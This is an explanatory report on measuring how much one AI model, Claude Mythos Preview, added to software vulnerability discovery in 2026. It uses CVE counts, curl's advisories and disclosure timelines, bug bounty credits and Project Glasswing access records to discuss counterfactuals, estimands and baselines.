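# Measuring how much one AI model adds: causal evidence from vulnerability, patch and bug bounty records

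## The question and the records used to answer it

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its makers did not intend, such as leak a password or run someone else's code. When a flaw becomes public, it is usually added to the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which has given each flaw a standard identifier since 1999. Researchers use the list's growth to estimate roughly how many flaws people are finding.

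*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review led from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found that vulnerability disclosures more than doubled in 2026. Meanwhile, large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, had become good at finding errors in code. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview drew particular attention, and some accounts linked the new disclosures to it.

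People will probably keep crediting new AI models when vulnerability disclosures rise after a release. It is hard to check whether a model caused the rise, because the organisations that got it were often also using other AI tools, hiring people and changing their procedures in the same months.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic, a US AI company, announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It is a general-purpose model with no special training for security work, but Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic chose not to offer the model to the public and instead set up Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use it to find and fix flaws in their own software and in open-source code, which anyone may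 read and reuse.

The twelve launch partners were Anthropic, Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chip and network suppliers NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. IBM announced on 19 May that it had joined. On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

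Anthropic's terms bar companies controlled from China or Russia from using any of its models, and independent researchers who look for flaws in other companies' products never had access to Mythos Preview. The economist Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, uses this difference in access to compare firms with and without the model.

On 7 April, the day of the announcement, Anthropic wrote that many partners had already been using the model "for several weeks", so that date does not mark the start of use. The end of the period is also unclear, because in October Anthropic moved Glasswing members to a new access tier that includes later models. Membership since then does not imply use of Mythos Preview in particular.

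### One flaw from discovery to public record

A flaw in curl is an example of what the records describe. curl is an open-source program and code library for transferring data, with more than twenty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. In May 2026 its maintainers received a report from a Mythos scan, and one finding in it became CVE-2026-8286. curl could reuse an existing connection that had started in clear text and then switched to encryption, even though its encryption settings did not match the ones the user had asked for.

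The dates below come from curl's advisory, *CVE-2026-8286* (2026), from the copy of the official record in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-8286* (2026), and from the page *CVE-2026-8286* (2026) kept by the maker of Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Step | Public trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Finder | Report reaches curl | Report date and finder credit in the advisory |
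| 11 May | curl, as issuer | Reserves an identifier | Reservation date in the CVE record |
| 17 June | curl, as vendor | Warns a mailing list of operating-system makers | Line in the advisory's timeline |
| 24 June | curl, as vendor | Releases version 8.21.0 with the fix | New version, code change, advisory |
| 26 June | Ubuntu | Opens its own page on the flaw | Patched packages for seven listed Ubuntu releases |
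| 3 July | curl, as issuer | Publishes the CVE record | Entry in the CVE list |

Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, signed up for access to the model through the Linux Foundation but did not receive it. Someone who already had access offered to run the scan for him (Stenberg 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). The scan covered 178,000 lines of code. No public record shows exactly when the vulnerability was found, only that it was on or before 6 May.

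curl's security team spent some hours checking the five "confirmed security vulnerabilities" in the scan report and accepted one. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already covers, and the team judged the last an ordinary bug. Whoever receives a report has to validate its findings this way, whatever tool produced it, and rejected findings get no CVE record. People outside the project know that there were five only because Stenberg wrote about them.

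**Reporting and payment.** Many vendors (the companies or projects that make the software) run a bug bounty, which pays outside researchers for each valid report. Researchers can also report through a coordinator such as the Zero Day Initiative, which passes findings on to the vendor. In both cases, the public record is usually a line thanking the finder by name. The machine-readable version of the curl advisory also links to the original report on HackerOne, a platform that hosts many bounties. curl had stopped paying for reports by then. *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how the project closed its bounty after a run of worthless AI-written reports, then received a large number of good ones from about March.

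The MITRE Corporation maintains the CVE Program, and the US Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency CISA sponsor it. MITRE assigns some CVE identifiers, and authorised organisations, formally called CVE Numbering Authorities and here called issuers, assign others. Microsoft, Apple, Google, Cisco and curl are issuers for their own products. Stenberg (2026) says openly in *a CVE dispute* that the role appeals to curl because the project itself decides whether a problem in its code gets an identifier. If a vendor is not an issuer, or does not answer, a researcher can turn to an independent issuer such as VulDB and publish without the vendor's help.

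An issuer first reserves an identifier and later publishes its record. The issuer can also reject an entry that is invalid or duplicates another, and a vendor who contests a flaw can have the entry marked as disputed. In principle, each vulnerability has one record (CVE Program, *About CVE*), so Ubuntu's seven patched packages trace back to one record and one discovery.

curl published its advisory nine days before the CVE record became public. This happens often enough that the CVE Program has a name for it, "Reserved But Public", and asks people to report such cases. An analyst who counts CVE records by publication month would put this flaw in July, about eight weeks after the scan report reached curl.

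NIST runs the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which copies new CVE records, typically within an hour, and has traditionally added a severity score, a category of weakness and a list of affected products. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* calls this enrichment. The agency could not keep up with the volume of submissions. NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April 2026 the database would still list every record but enrich only priority ones, such as flaws that attackers already exploit. It would also stop routinely adding its own score where the issuer had supplied one. The change came eight days after the Mythos announcement, so a difference between severity scores from before and after April could reflect a change in the flaws or in the scoring.

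Severity ratings can differ widely even for one entry, as they do for the curl flaw. The curl project rated it Low, but Ubuntu's page and the entry from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, *CVE-2026-8286* (2026), both give it 8.1 out of 10, which counts as High.

Most flaws take longer than this one to become public. By convention, a finder waits 90 days before publishing, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users have time to update. Anthropic's May 2026 update on *Project Glasswing* calls disclosures a "lagging indicator" for that reason. The company estimated that it had by then reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, of which 75 had a patch and 65 had a public advisory. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing them, and those flaws may never reach the CVE list.

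### What it means to credit a model

Suppose a small company sells invoicing software. From February to April it discloses four flaws. At the start of May it buys a new AI model, and from May to July it discloses twelve. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the eight additional disclosures to the model.

But the company also hired a security engineer in May, and it already had an older AI scanner. Suppose the engineer and the old scanner would have found nine flaws between them in those three months. Those nine are the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened to the same company over the same period without the new model. The model's *uplift* is the change that having it causes in a real-world result, compared with a stated alternative. Here, the uplift is three more flaws found. Hiring the engineer is a *confound*, something that changed along with access to the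 model and also affected the outcome.

Nobody can observe the figure of nine, because the company bought the model and the same months without it never happened. Every method for measuring uplift estimates that figure from other companies, from earlier months, or from a trial that assigns the model at random.

A model searches a codebase through a program written by the company's staff or a supplier. The program splits the code into pieces, feeds them to the model, lets it check suspected flaws on a test copy, and discards findings that do not reproduce. This program, with its tools, instructions and checks, is called the *harness*. With the same harness, the old model might have found one or two of the three flaws. The curl scan's result also came from more than the model alone, since several copies of the model read files in parallel, a main session checked every candidate against the source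 code, and curl's own list of past vulnerabilities served as a guide to where similar ones might be.

### A rise after a launch

curl's release of 24 June fixed 18 vulnerabilities, the most in any single curl update. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* attributed them to a community effort that followed the Mythos finding in May. The order of events is right. The finder credits look rather different. A French computer emergency team reprinted twelve of the advisories in CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN678* (2026), and just one of the credits there mentions Mythos. Four go to a researcher at Aisle, a rival maker of AI security tools, among them the credit for the 25-year-old flaw in SecurityWeek's headline. Others name teams at Tencent and Microsoft.

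These credits cover only part of the work done at curl. Before the Mythos scan, AI tools from Aisle, Zeropath and OpenAI had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months. In early June, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits finished a week of searching the code in cooperation with OpenAI. Stenberg (2026) reports in his *Daniel's week* email of 12 June that the week produced 22 issues, one of which the project was treating as a confirmed vulnerability.

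The Mythos news may still have caused some of this. Anthropic wrote in May that Glasswing had spurred many organisations to scan their code with publicly available models. If so, the announcement raised disclosures among people who never had Mythos Preview. That effect is separate from uplift, which is what changes when an organisation has the model.

NIST also counted nearly a third more CVE submissions overall in the first three months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025. Early access might explain some of the increase in March, but it is hard to see how it explains the increase in January. The partners were also using more than one model. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for the security firm VulnCheck, quotes a Palo Alto Networks executive who lists Mythos, Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as models his teams had been using over the same weeks. Garrity considers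 AI the most likely reason for many of the jumps but does not attribute all of them to it.

Finder credits sometimes name the tool used, but they can't show what would have happened without it. The credit for CVE-2026-8286, "Andrew Nesbitt (powered by Mythos)", is good evidence of how the flaw came to light in May, but not of whether Aisle's researcher, who reported a different connection-reuse flaw a week later, would have found it by June. Some future credits may not identify a model. In the autumn curl joined OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans open-source projects on its own machines, and Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that he believes the company does not officially state which model does the scanning.

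### Passing a test and changing results

Mythos Preview solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking exercises from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Mosk notes that no model could solve those exercises a year earlier. The model also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network.

Such results show that a model can do something under set conditions. Uplift concerns what happened in an organisation that used the model, and a model that does well in tests can still add little in use. Benchmarks use puzzles, or flaws that the testers planted or reproduced, so, as Lbath and colleagues point out, a score does not establish what a system has achieved on real software or how much work a human still had to do. A capable model will find little in code that other tools have just cleaned, and even one that finds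 a great deal may change few outcomes if the maintainers have no time to check its reports.

Evidence from use does not settle the matter by itself either. Stenberg concluded from the curl scan that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, since earlier tools had led to more fixes. But he concedes that those tools ran first, when the easy bugs had not yet been found, so his tally cannot rank Mythos against them. Several Glasswing partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before, but this compares them only with their own past and has the same gap as the invoicing company's sum.

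### Who needs the answer

An AI laboratory deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much it would help defenders and attackers beyond what the public can already use. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because it judged that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. That decision hurts defenders without access, and how much it hurts them depends on how much more the model would help them than the tools they already have.

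Governments face a similar problem when they consider who should have access. Anthropic discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials and consulted the government before the June expansion. Mosk argues that restricted release makes software security uneven between countries. If most of the recent gains came from tools that anyone can buy, access rules for one model matter less than Mosk implies.

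Buyers have less money at stake and a narrower question. Once their credits ran out, Glasswing participants were to pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) they sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million it produced. A firm that already runs two AI scanners wants to know what it would gain for that money on its own code if it kept both.

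## Choosing what the model is compared with

A firm that already runs two AI scanners will usually gain less from Mythos Preview than a firm with none, even if the model does the same work at both. Any claim about how much a model adds therefore needs to include the alternative the model is compared with. Statisticians call the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate its *estimand*. Defining it means specifying the alternative, the outcome and the period.

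### Four alternatives

For the invoicing company, let Y(...) be the number of flaws it would find from May to July using the AI tools in the brackets, with everything else the same, including the new engineer. These numbers are *potential outcomes*, and the company observes only one of them. N is the new model, P is the previous model in the same harness, and S is the scanner the company already had. The company used S and N and found twelve flaws, so Y(S + N) = 12. Suppose we also knew that Y(none) = 5, Y(S) = 9, Y(N) = 10 and Y(S + P) = 10.

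| Alternative to the new model | Difference | Extra flaws |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Y(N) − Y(none) | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| The previous model in the same harness | Y(S + N) − Y(S + P) | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| The best other tool available, here the scanner | Y(N) − Y(S) | 10 − 9 = 1 |
| The tools already in use, with all of them kept | Y(S + N) − Y(S) | 12 − 9 = 3 |

Each row is a true effect of the same model in the same three months. A study of many companies estimates the average of one of these effects across the companies.

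The last row is *marginal uplift*, which is what one model adds when the other tools stay in place. This is the figure to use when deciding whether to renew the subscription. If the company can afford only one tool, choosing the model means finding one more flaw. The comparison with the previous model is closest to what people mean when they call a new model a breakthrough, because the harness stays the same. The comparison with no AI gives the largest number, but few of the organisations that had Mythos Preview in 2026 were choosing between it and no AI.

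### An offer of access and actual use

It can be hard to say whether a project had access to a model, and from what date. Stenberg had an offer and a signed contract but never a login, and he received only a scan that someone else ran for him. An analyst who defines access by offers would count curl as having the model from the spring, while one who defines it by scans would count it from early May. An analyst who requires hands-on use would not count curl at all.

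Z is 1 for an organisation that gets an offer and 0 for one that does not. The effect of the offer is the average of Y where Z = 1 minus the average where Z = 0. Trial statisticians call this the *intention-to-treat effect*. The Z = 1 average includes organisations that accept the offer and then do nothing.

Suppose a programme randomly chooses 100 of 200 open-source projects and offers them access to the model. Forty use it. On average, the 100 projects with an offer find two more flaws each than the 100 without, so the offer leads them to find 200 more flaws in total. If the offer works only through use of the model, and no project in the other group uses it, those 200 extra finds all come from the 40 users, an average of five each.

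The condition can easily fail. Glasswing members got usage credits and a good deal of attention along with the model, and a project that expects many findings might put a second person on security before it runs a scan. Comparing the 40 users with the 60 non-users doesn't solve the problem, because the projects that use the model are probably the ones with time to spare, and they might have found more flaws even without it.

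A government deciding who gets access to the model needs to know the effect of offering access, because that is what it controls, while a maintainer who already has access needs to know the effect of using the model.

### Clearing a backlog

The first scan with a new tool can find flaws that have built up over the life of the code, while later scans mostly find flaws that developers have added since. Suppose a program contains 200 flaws, its developers add six a month, and a new tool can recognise half of all flaws. The first scan finds 100, and the tool then finds three a month. The total for the year is 133, whereas multiplying the first month's count by twelve would give 1,200.

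A study that stops after one quarter mostly measures the clearing of existing bugs. That may be the right measure for a vendor that wants to know how much safer its product is now, but it is a poor guide to how many maintainers the vendor will need next year.

Most of the surge in curl CVEs in 2026 came from flaws that were already in the code when the Mythos report arrived. The project had published 188 CVEs by then, and *curl 8.23.0* (Stenberg, 2026) puts the total at 239 in mid-October, an increase of 51. curl's table of affected versions lists 46 published flaws in version 8.20.0, which came out a week before the report, and all 46 are among those 51. The other five entered the code later. That number will probably grow, since people have had less time to search the newer code.

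### When two tools find the same flaws

In another invented example, tool A finds 300 flaws in a program and tool B finds 240. Both tools find 180 of the same flaws, so together they find 300 + 240 − 180 = 360 distinct flaws.

| | Running alone | Running after the other tool | Shapley average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 300 | 120 | 210 |
| Tool B | 240 | 60 | 150 |
| Sum | 540 | 180 | 360 |

A firm with no tools gains 300 flaws by buying A. A firm that already has B gains 120 by adding A, and a firm with both would lose the same 120 by cancelling A. If both vendors advertise what their tools find alone, their claims add up to 540 flaws, which counts 180 flaws twice. Adding up the marginal figures gives too low a total, because it leaves out the flaws that both tools can find.

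The last column uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing what a group earns together. The rule averages what each tool adds across every order in which the tools could be introduced. Tool A adds 300 if it comes first and 120 if it comes second, for an average of 210. Tool B adds 240 if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, for an average of 150. With two tools, this is the same as splitting the 180 shared flaws equally. The shares always add up to the total, so the rule is a reasonable way to split a bill or a bonus.

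Buying tool A increases the number of flaws found by 300 or by 120, depending on which tools the firm already has, and never by its Shapley share of 210. If a third tool arrives that finds the same 300 flaws as A, A's share drops from 210 to 120 even though A has not changed, and cancelling A would not reduce the number of flaws found. A tool's share of the credit depends on which other tools are present, and it does not estimate what would have happened without the model.

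Real records usually show the tools run in only one order. If A runs first and the firm fixes what it finds, A will get 300 finder credits and B will get 60. If B had run first, A would have got 120 and B 240, even though each tool's ability is the same in both cases.

Overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws neither tool has found. B finds 180 of the 300 flaws that A finds, or 60%. If B finds 60% of all flaws, and it found 240, there are 400 in total. The two tools together found 360, so 40 remain. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, from the share of tagged fish in a second catch. The estimate is too low when both tools tend to find the same easy flaws, which seems likely for AI tools.

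### The Mythos scan of curl

Mythos Preview searched curl's code after many other tools had. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg estimates that earlier AI tools had already led to perhaps a dozen or more CVEs. Before that, the project had used conventional code analysers and years of fuzzing, which means feeding a program masses of malformed input to see what breaks. The Mythos report listed five vulnerabilities, one of which was valid, and about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms among the bugs. Like the 120 for tool A, the one valid vulnerability measures what a tool adds after others have run.

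Stenberg judged on 11 May that Mythos might be a little better than earlier tools, but not by enough to matter much in code analysis. He acknowledged that it could do far better on other code. SecurityWeek reported some support for his view from Erik Cabetas of Include Security, who had heard of similar results from several organisations with access to Mythos. Mozilla, however, credits Mythos with helping to find more than 270 flaws in Firefox.

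The other reading is that earlier tools and audits had left little to find. The Mythos report found no memory-safety flaws (errors in how a program reads, writes or releases memory) and attributed this to curl's defences and history of audits.

Later finds make it unlikely that curl had run out of flaws. Aisle reported a password leak eight days after the Mythos report (curl, *CVE-2026-8926*, 2026), and a Microsoft team reported a different flaw on 19 May (curl, *CVE-2026-9545*, 2026). By July, curl listed 18 flaws in version 8.20.0, three of them memory-safety flaws. By November it listed 46, one of which came from the Mythos scan. Other people found vulnerabilities in authentication and connection reuse, both of which the Mythos report had listed among the areas the scan covered.

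The other 45 took many people months of work, so comparing that total with Mythos's one is misleading. Aisle (2026) writes that Stenberg's post of 11 May set off a wave of research on curl. In late May the project was getting more than one security report a day, twice the 2025 rate, according to *curl up 2026 summary*. One confirmed vulnerability may be a normal result for a single search of this code, since the Trail of Bits engineer also found one in a week of searching.

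Aisle says it found six of the 18 flaws in the June release, a better result, but it does not say how many runs or how much computing that took. Its first search of curl, in the autumn of 2025, found five CVEs but missed these six flaws, which were already in the code by version 8.15.0 from that summer.

For a while in August, curl seemed to have few vulnerabilities left to find. The project had refused vulnerability reports throughout July to give its maintainers a rest, and they feared being overwhelmed when it reopened. Stenberg (2026), in his *Daniel's week* email of 8 August, counted seven reports in the first week, one of them valid. He reported on 14 August that curl had confirmed no new vulnerabilities the next week. On 24 August he wrote that Mythos could not find any more and that OpenAI's Codex Security tool showed an empty list.

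Aisle then ran its own system and sent 29 reports. Six became CVEs, all rated Low (Fort, 2026, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*). Stanislav Fort works for Aisle, and the post is partly an advertisement, but curl's maintainers decided which findings deserved a CVE. According to Stenberg's email of 5 September, most of the issues still in curl's queue also came from Aisle. The October release fixed 24 more vulnerabilities. One was the first rated High since 2023 (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

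Anthropic's OSS-Scanner service searched curl in November and claimed 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports that the project accepted five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and dismissed four, and that it had recently raised its bar for a Low-severity vulnerability. The scan produced five times as many accepted vulnerabilities as the one in May, although curl had removed dozens of flaws in the meantime. Depletion alone should have led to fewer. But Anthropic may well have used a newer model or more computing, so the result can't be credited to Mythos Preview.

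The strong version of the depletion argument is wrong, because curl still had at least 46 findable flaws in May. It may still be true that the remaining flaws were so obscure that any single scan would catch only a few. The records fit this milder version about as well as they fit Stenberg's view that Mythos was nothing special.

A rerun on old code could show whether the flaws were hard to find or Mythos Preview performed poorly. Mythos Preview, Aisle's system and the other tools would each get the same computing budget and the same number of passes over curl 8.20.0. The 46 published flaws would serve as a partial answer key. Mythos Preview came out before curl published any of them, so it cannot have learned them in training, but a newer model might have. If every tool finds one or two, the flaws were hard to find. If the others find ten and Mythos Preview finds one, the model or its harness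 was weak. Aisle supplied a good share of the 46 flaws, so the test would favour Aisle unless curl's maintainers also judged any new findings.

A second rerun, on a version from before the AI scans of 2025, would show what Mythos finds when the bugs those scans caught are still in the code. If it finds far more there than the other tools do, running after them explains much of why it found so little in May. Contamination is harder to rule out in this test, because the fixes from 2025 were public and could be in the model's training data.

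### Stating an estimand in one sentence

A usable claim about a model fits this template:

> The study estimates the effect of [using, or being offered] [a model in a named harness], rather than [the alternative], on [an outcome, and who judges it] in [which code or organisations] over [a period], while [other tools and staff] [stay the same, or change freely].

For the May scan of curl, it gives:

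The comparison is between using Mythos Preview for one scan, in the harness behind the report of 6 May, and running no such scan. The effect is the difference in the number of vulnerabilities that curl's security team confirms in curl's source code by the release of 24 June 2026. In both cases, curl's other tools and outside researchers carry on as before.

The answer is one if nobody else would have found the flaw by 24 June, and zero if somebody would have, leaving aside searches inspired by Stenberg's post. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, he makes the same point about the November findings, which he thinks other people would probably have reported if Anthropic had not. His verdict on Mythos, however, compares it with other tools. Testing that verdict requires comparing Mythos with Aisle, Zeropath or Codex Security scanning the same code on the same budget, and the May scan provides no number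 for that comparison.

Fort sums up the August results as "six to zero". The claim that his data come closest to supporting is:

The effect of using Aisle's system on curl in late August 2026 is the difference between the number of vulnerabilities that curl's security team confirms by the 2 September release and the number it would confirm if the system were not used. In both cases, outside researchers carry on as before, and Mythos, Zeropath and Codex Security have already stopped finding anything new.

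Here Aisle added at most six flaws, and probably close to six, since few other people would have found the same ones in nine days. Fort also argues that specialised systems can outperform those of the big AI laboratories. Testing that would require comparing Aisle with a Mythos run on the same budget, using code that neither system had searched. By August curl had already fixed the flaws Mythos found earlier, so Mythos finding none that month was partly a result of its own previous work. Aisle had also searched curl before and still found six, which counts in its favour, but Fort does not report how much computing either system used.

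## What vulnerability and patch counts measure

An estimand has to name an outcome, and for most organisations the only outcomes outsiders can count are published CVE records and patches. Outsiders can follow individual reports to curl, but only because Stenberg writes about them. A flaw adds to the CVE or patch count only after several people have worked on it, and many of them may never use the model.

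### From a hidden flaw to a published record

Let L be the number of *latent flaws*, which exist in the code but which nobody has reported yet. The number of records published in a year, C, is then roughly

C = L × f × v × r × i × p

Here f is the share of latent flaws that somebody finds, v is the share of those finds that a reviewer confirms, and r is the share of confirmed flaws that get a fix. Of the fixed flaws, i is the share that get a CVE identifier, and p is the share of those that appear in the CVE list before the year ends. A better model mainly raises f, but it can also raise v and r if staff use it to check and repair flaws. The other terms depend on how much code exists, on issuers' policies and on timing.

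The order varies in practice. curl reserved an identifier for the Mythos finding six weeks before it released the fix, and some flaws get a record without ever getting a fix. The formula is still good enough to show the problem, as in this invented example:

| Step | First year | Next year, with a busier issuer | Next year, with a better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent flaws | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
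| Found | 10%, or 1,000 | 10%, or 1,000 | 20%, or 2,000 |
| Confirmed | 80%, or 800 | 80%, or 800 | 40%, or 800 |
| Fixed | 75%, or 600 | 75%, or 600 | 75%, or 600 |
| Given an identifier | 50%, or 300 | 80%, or 480 | 50%, or 300 |
| Published within the year | 50%, or 150 | 62.5%, or 300 | 50%, or 150 |

The busier issuer gives identifiers to more of the fixed flaws and publishes them sooner, so the count doubles although nobody has found an extra flaw. The better model doubles the number of finds, but the reviewers can still confirm only 800, so the count stays at 150. If both companies had bought a model that year, a before-and-after comparison would make it look as if the useless model had found 150 extra flaws and the useful model none.

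Lbath and colleagues found that confirmation rates for vulnerability reports ranged from about 5% at curl in 2025 to 97% at wolfSSL, a library for encrypted connections. Outside maintainers fixed between 5% and 26% of the reports that finders sent them in bulk, but between 58% and 94% of the reports from programmes that select what they send. Those programmes also chose different targets, so selection may not explain the whole gap.

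Because the terms multiply, modest increases in each can produce a large increase in the count. If the share of flaws found and the share that gets an identifier both rise by half, the count grows by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The whole CVE list grew by almost exactly that factor in 2026.

### The CVE list in 2026

Issuers published 39,638 records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues, who used a copy of the list dated 31 October. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. The number of records rose for every class of weakness and for about two thirds of the largest issuers. But two thirds of the increase came from six issuers: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel project, Google's Chrome and Microsoft. A change of practice at a few organisations can therefore change the total substantially.

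Vendors and projects published 2.8 times as many records about their own products as a year earlier, although that number had never grown more than 1.3-fold in a year between 2019 and 2025. Records from third parties, such as researchers and bounty programmes, rose 1.6-fold. Lbath and colleagues suggest that code owners have gained the most from AI discovery, which is plausible because owners can scan their code before anyone else sees it and can fix what they find. But owners also decide which of their own flaws get an identifier. The study also groups hosting services with vendors, so GitHub's records for projects on its platform probably count as vendor records, although GitHub doesn't own that code.

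Lbath and colleagues counted 268 records in 2025 that credit an AI system with the find, and 2,290 from January to October 2026. That increase of 2,022 is about 4% of the total increase of 50,111 records. Only 43% of the 2026 records name any finder, and few of those mention a tool, so these figures are a lower bound on AI involvement but not on uplift.

The 2026 records name 10,326 distinct finders, up from 3,987 a year earlier. People or teams that no earlier record since 2018 had named received 70% of the credits, up from 51% in 2025. A model available only to selected organisations is unlikely to explain most of these newcomers. Tools that anyone can buy or download are a more likely explanation, perhaps along with the publicity.

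From July to October 2026, finders reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025. Recent code cannot explain these flaws, which counts against the idea that people simply wrote more bad code. However, most of the increase followed the general rise in records, and the researchers could date only 2% to 3% of flaws outside the Linux kernel.

The time from report to fix barely changed. In a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, the yearly median stayed between 96 and 119 days from 2016 to 2026. Chrome's median for outside reports was 44 days in 2025 and between 36 and 45 in 2026. If vendors really fixed far more flaws at the same speed, they must have added staff, automated some of the work or had capacity to spare. The first two would confound any estimate of what a discovery model adds.

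These medians cover only reports that have a fix, so a growing backlog of unfixed reports would not show up at first. The latest quarter in the Zero Day Initiative sample had a median of 148 days, the highest in the series, but that figure is based on only six weeks and 28 cases.

Attacks also did not clearly speed up. Among flaws that CISA added to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities within 90 days of the CVE record, the median delay was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. The 90-day limit makes the years comparable but leaves out slower attacks.

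### Old flaws with new identifiers

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, forecasts the number of CVE records each year. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) examines why the count for the first four months of 2026 exceeded the forecast. Compared with the same months of 2025, GitHub's records rose from 785 to 4,313 and VulnCheck's from 26 to 837. GitHub was assigning CVE identifiers to flaws already listed in its own advisory database, and VulnCheck to flaws that no other issuer had claimed. Gamblin concluded that the increase was mostly an expansion of the catalogue, not a "vulnerability explosion".

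FIRST's mid-year update, which Gamblin wrote with Eireann Leverett, gives AI more weight but keeps the other causes. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) summarises them as issuers clearing backlogs, more software in the world, and open-source projects getting sustained scrutiny for the first time. In the formula, backfilling old records raises i, more software raises L, and newly examined projects raise f. The last cause is hard to separate from AI. Some of these projects may have gone unexamined because a human audit cost too much, in which case cheap AI tools are why anyone looked. Still, almost any competent tool will find something in code that nobody has checked before, so these finds need not depend on a particular model.

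According to GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026), private vulnerability reports rose from about 550 a week in January to more than 3,000 a week for most of May. Backfilling GitHub's own database would not produce this increase, because the private reports came from outside. Requests for CVE identifiers reached almost 4,000 in May, nearly ten times the figure a year earlier, and GitHub kept granting between 91% and 94% of them. Garrity quotes Madison Oliver Ficorilli, who leads GitHub's advisory team, as saying that no single reporter accounted for more than about 3% of the volume.

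Later numbers also fit new discovery better than backfilling. Gamblin expected GitHub's growth to level off once the old advisories had identifiers, and his revised forecast for October was 5,784 records. The actual figure was nearly three times that. Backfilling probably accounted for much of the rise in early 2026 but far less of it by autumn, when Oracle and Microsoft were publishing far more than before.

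GitHub's records for 2025 show that such counts can easily move in opposite directions. GitHub reported in *A year of open source vulnerability trends* that it issued 35% more CVE records than in 2024. But the number of advisories its staff reviewed fell to 4,101, the lowest in four years, because they backfilled fewer old flaws. Newly reported vulnerabilities grew 19%, according to daily.dev's summary of the report. An analyst who looked only at reviewed advisories would have wrongly concluded that people were finding fewer flaws.

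### What each baseline assumes

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, avoids much of the backfilling problem by counting only High and Critical flaws published by 21 well-known organisations. VulnCheck is not one of them, and for GitHub the count includes only flaws in GitHub's own products. In June 2026, the 21 organisations published more than 3.5 times as many serious flaws as in the highest month before the Mythos announcement, which is a stricter baseline than an average month. This is good evidence that something changed besides how flaws are catalogued.

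The 3.5-fold figure is weaker evidence about Mythos. At least eight of the 21 are Glasswing firms or belong to one, and the figure pools them with the rest. Epoch AI also warns that part of the spike may come from greater interest in looking for bugs. As with curl, the announcement could raise that interest even where nobody had the model.

The much-repeated figure of 46% above forecast comes from Gamblin, who compares 20,293 records from January to April with a forecast of 13,873. The forecast totals 43,757 for the year, 9% below the 48,185 records that Trend Micro's *Making Sense of the Vulnpocalypse* (2026) gives for 2025. So part of the overshoot arises because the forecast was for a decline after years of growth.

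FIRST's headline forecast in February was higher, with a median of 59,427 and a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673 (Infosecurity Magazine, *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*, 2026). Gamblin's revised total of 65,632 would be only 10% above that median. If November and December match October, the year will end at about 123,600, just outside the interval. FIRST therefore treated almost the whole surge as possible before anyone outside Anthropic's circle had heard of Mythos Preview.

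Garrity compared individual suppliers' disclosures from January to mid-May with those from the same period of 2025. Chrome's rose 563%, VMware's 181%, Apache's 170%, Mozilla's 157%, HPE's 132% and F5's 114%. Chrome had only 52 records in the first four months of 2025 by Gamblin's count, so a few hundred more produce a large percentage increase. These suppliers also stand out because they grew the most. Disclosures from Palo Alto Networks, which talked openly about using Mythos, rose 37%.

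| Comparison | Result | What it assumes would have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| January to October 2026 with the same months of 2025 | 2.3 times | The 2025 figures would have repeated, with no growth |
| Vendors' own records, after allowing for growth of 1.3 times | About 2.2 times (2.8 ÷ 1.3) | The fastest yearly growth since 2019 would have continued |
| June 2026 with the highest month before Mythos | More than 3.5 times | June would at most have equalled the old record |
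| January to April 2026 with Gamblin's forecast series | 46% higher | The forecast model was right about the months without the change |
| Each supplier's early 2026 with its early 2025 | From 37% to 563% higher in the cases above | Early 2025 was an ordinary period for that supplier |

Even with a perfect baseline, each comparison would estimate the combined effect of everything that changed in 2026. The comparison with vendors' earlier growth is the most reasonable of the five for judging whether 2026 was unusual, but it still can't separate the effect of a new model from the effect of a new policy on identifiers.

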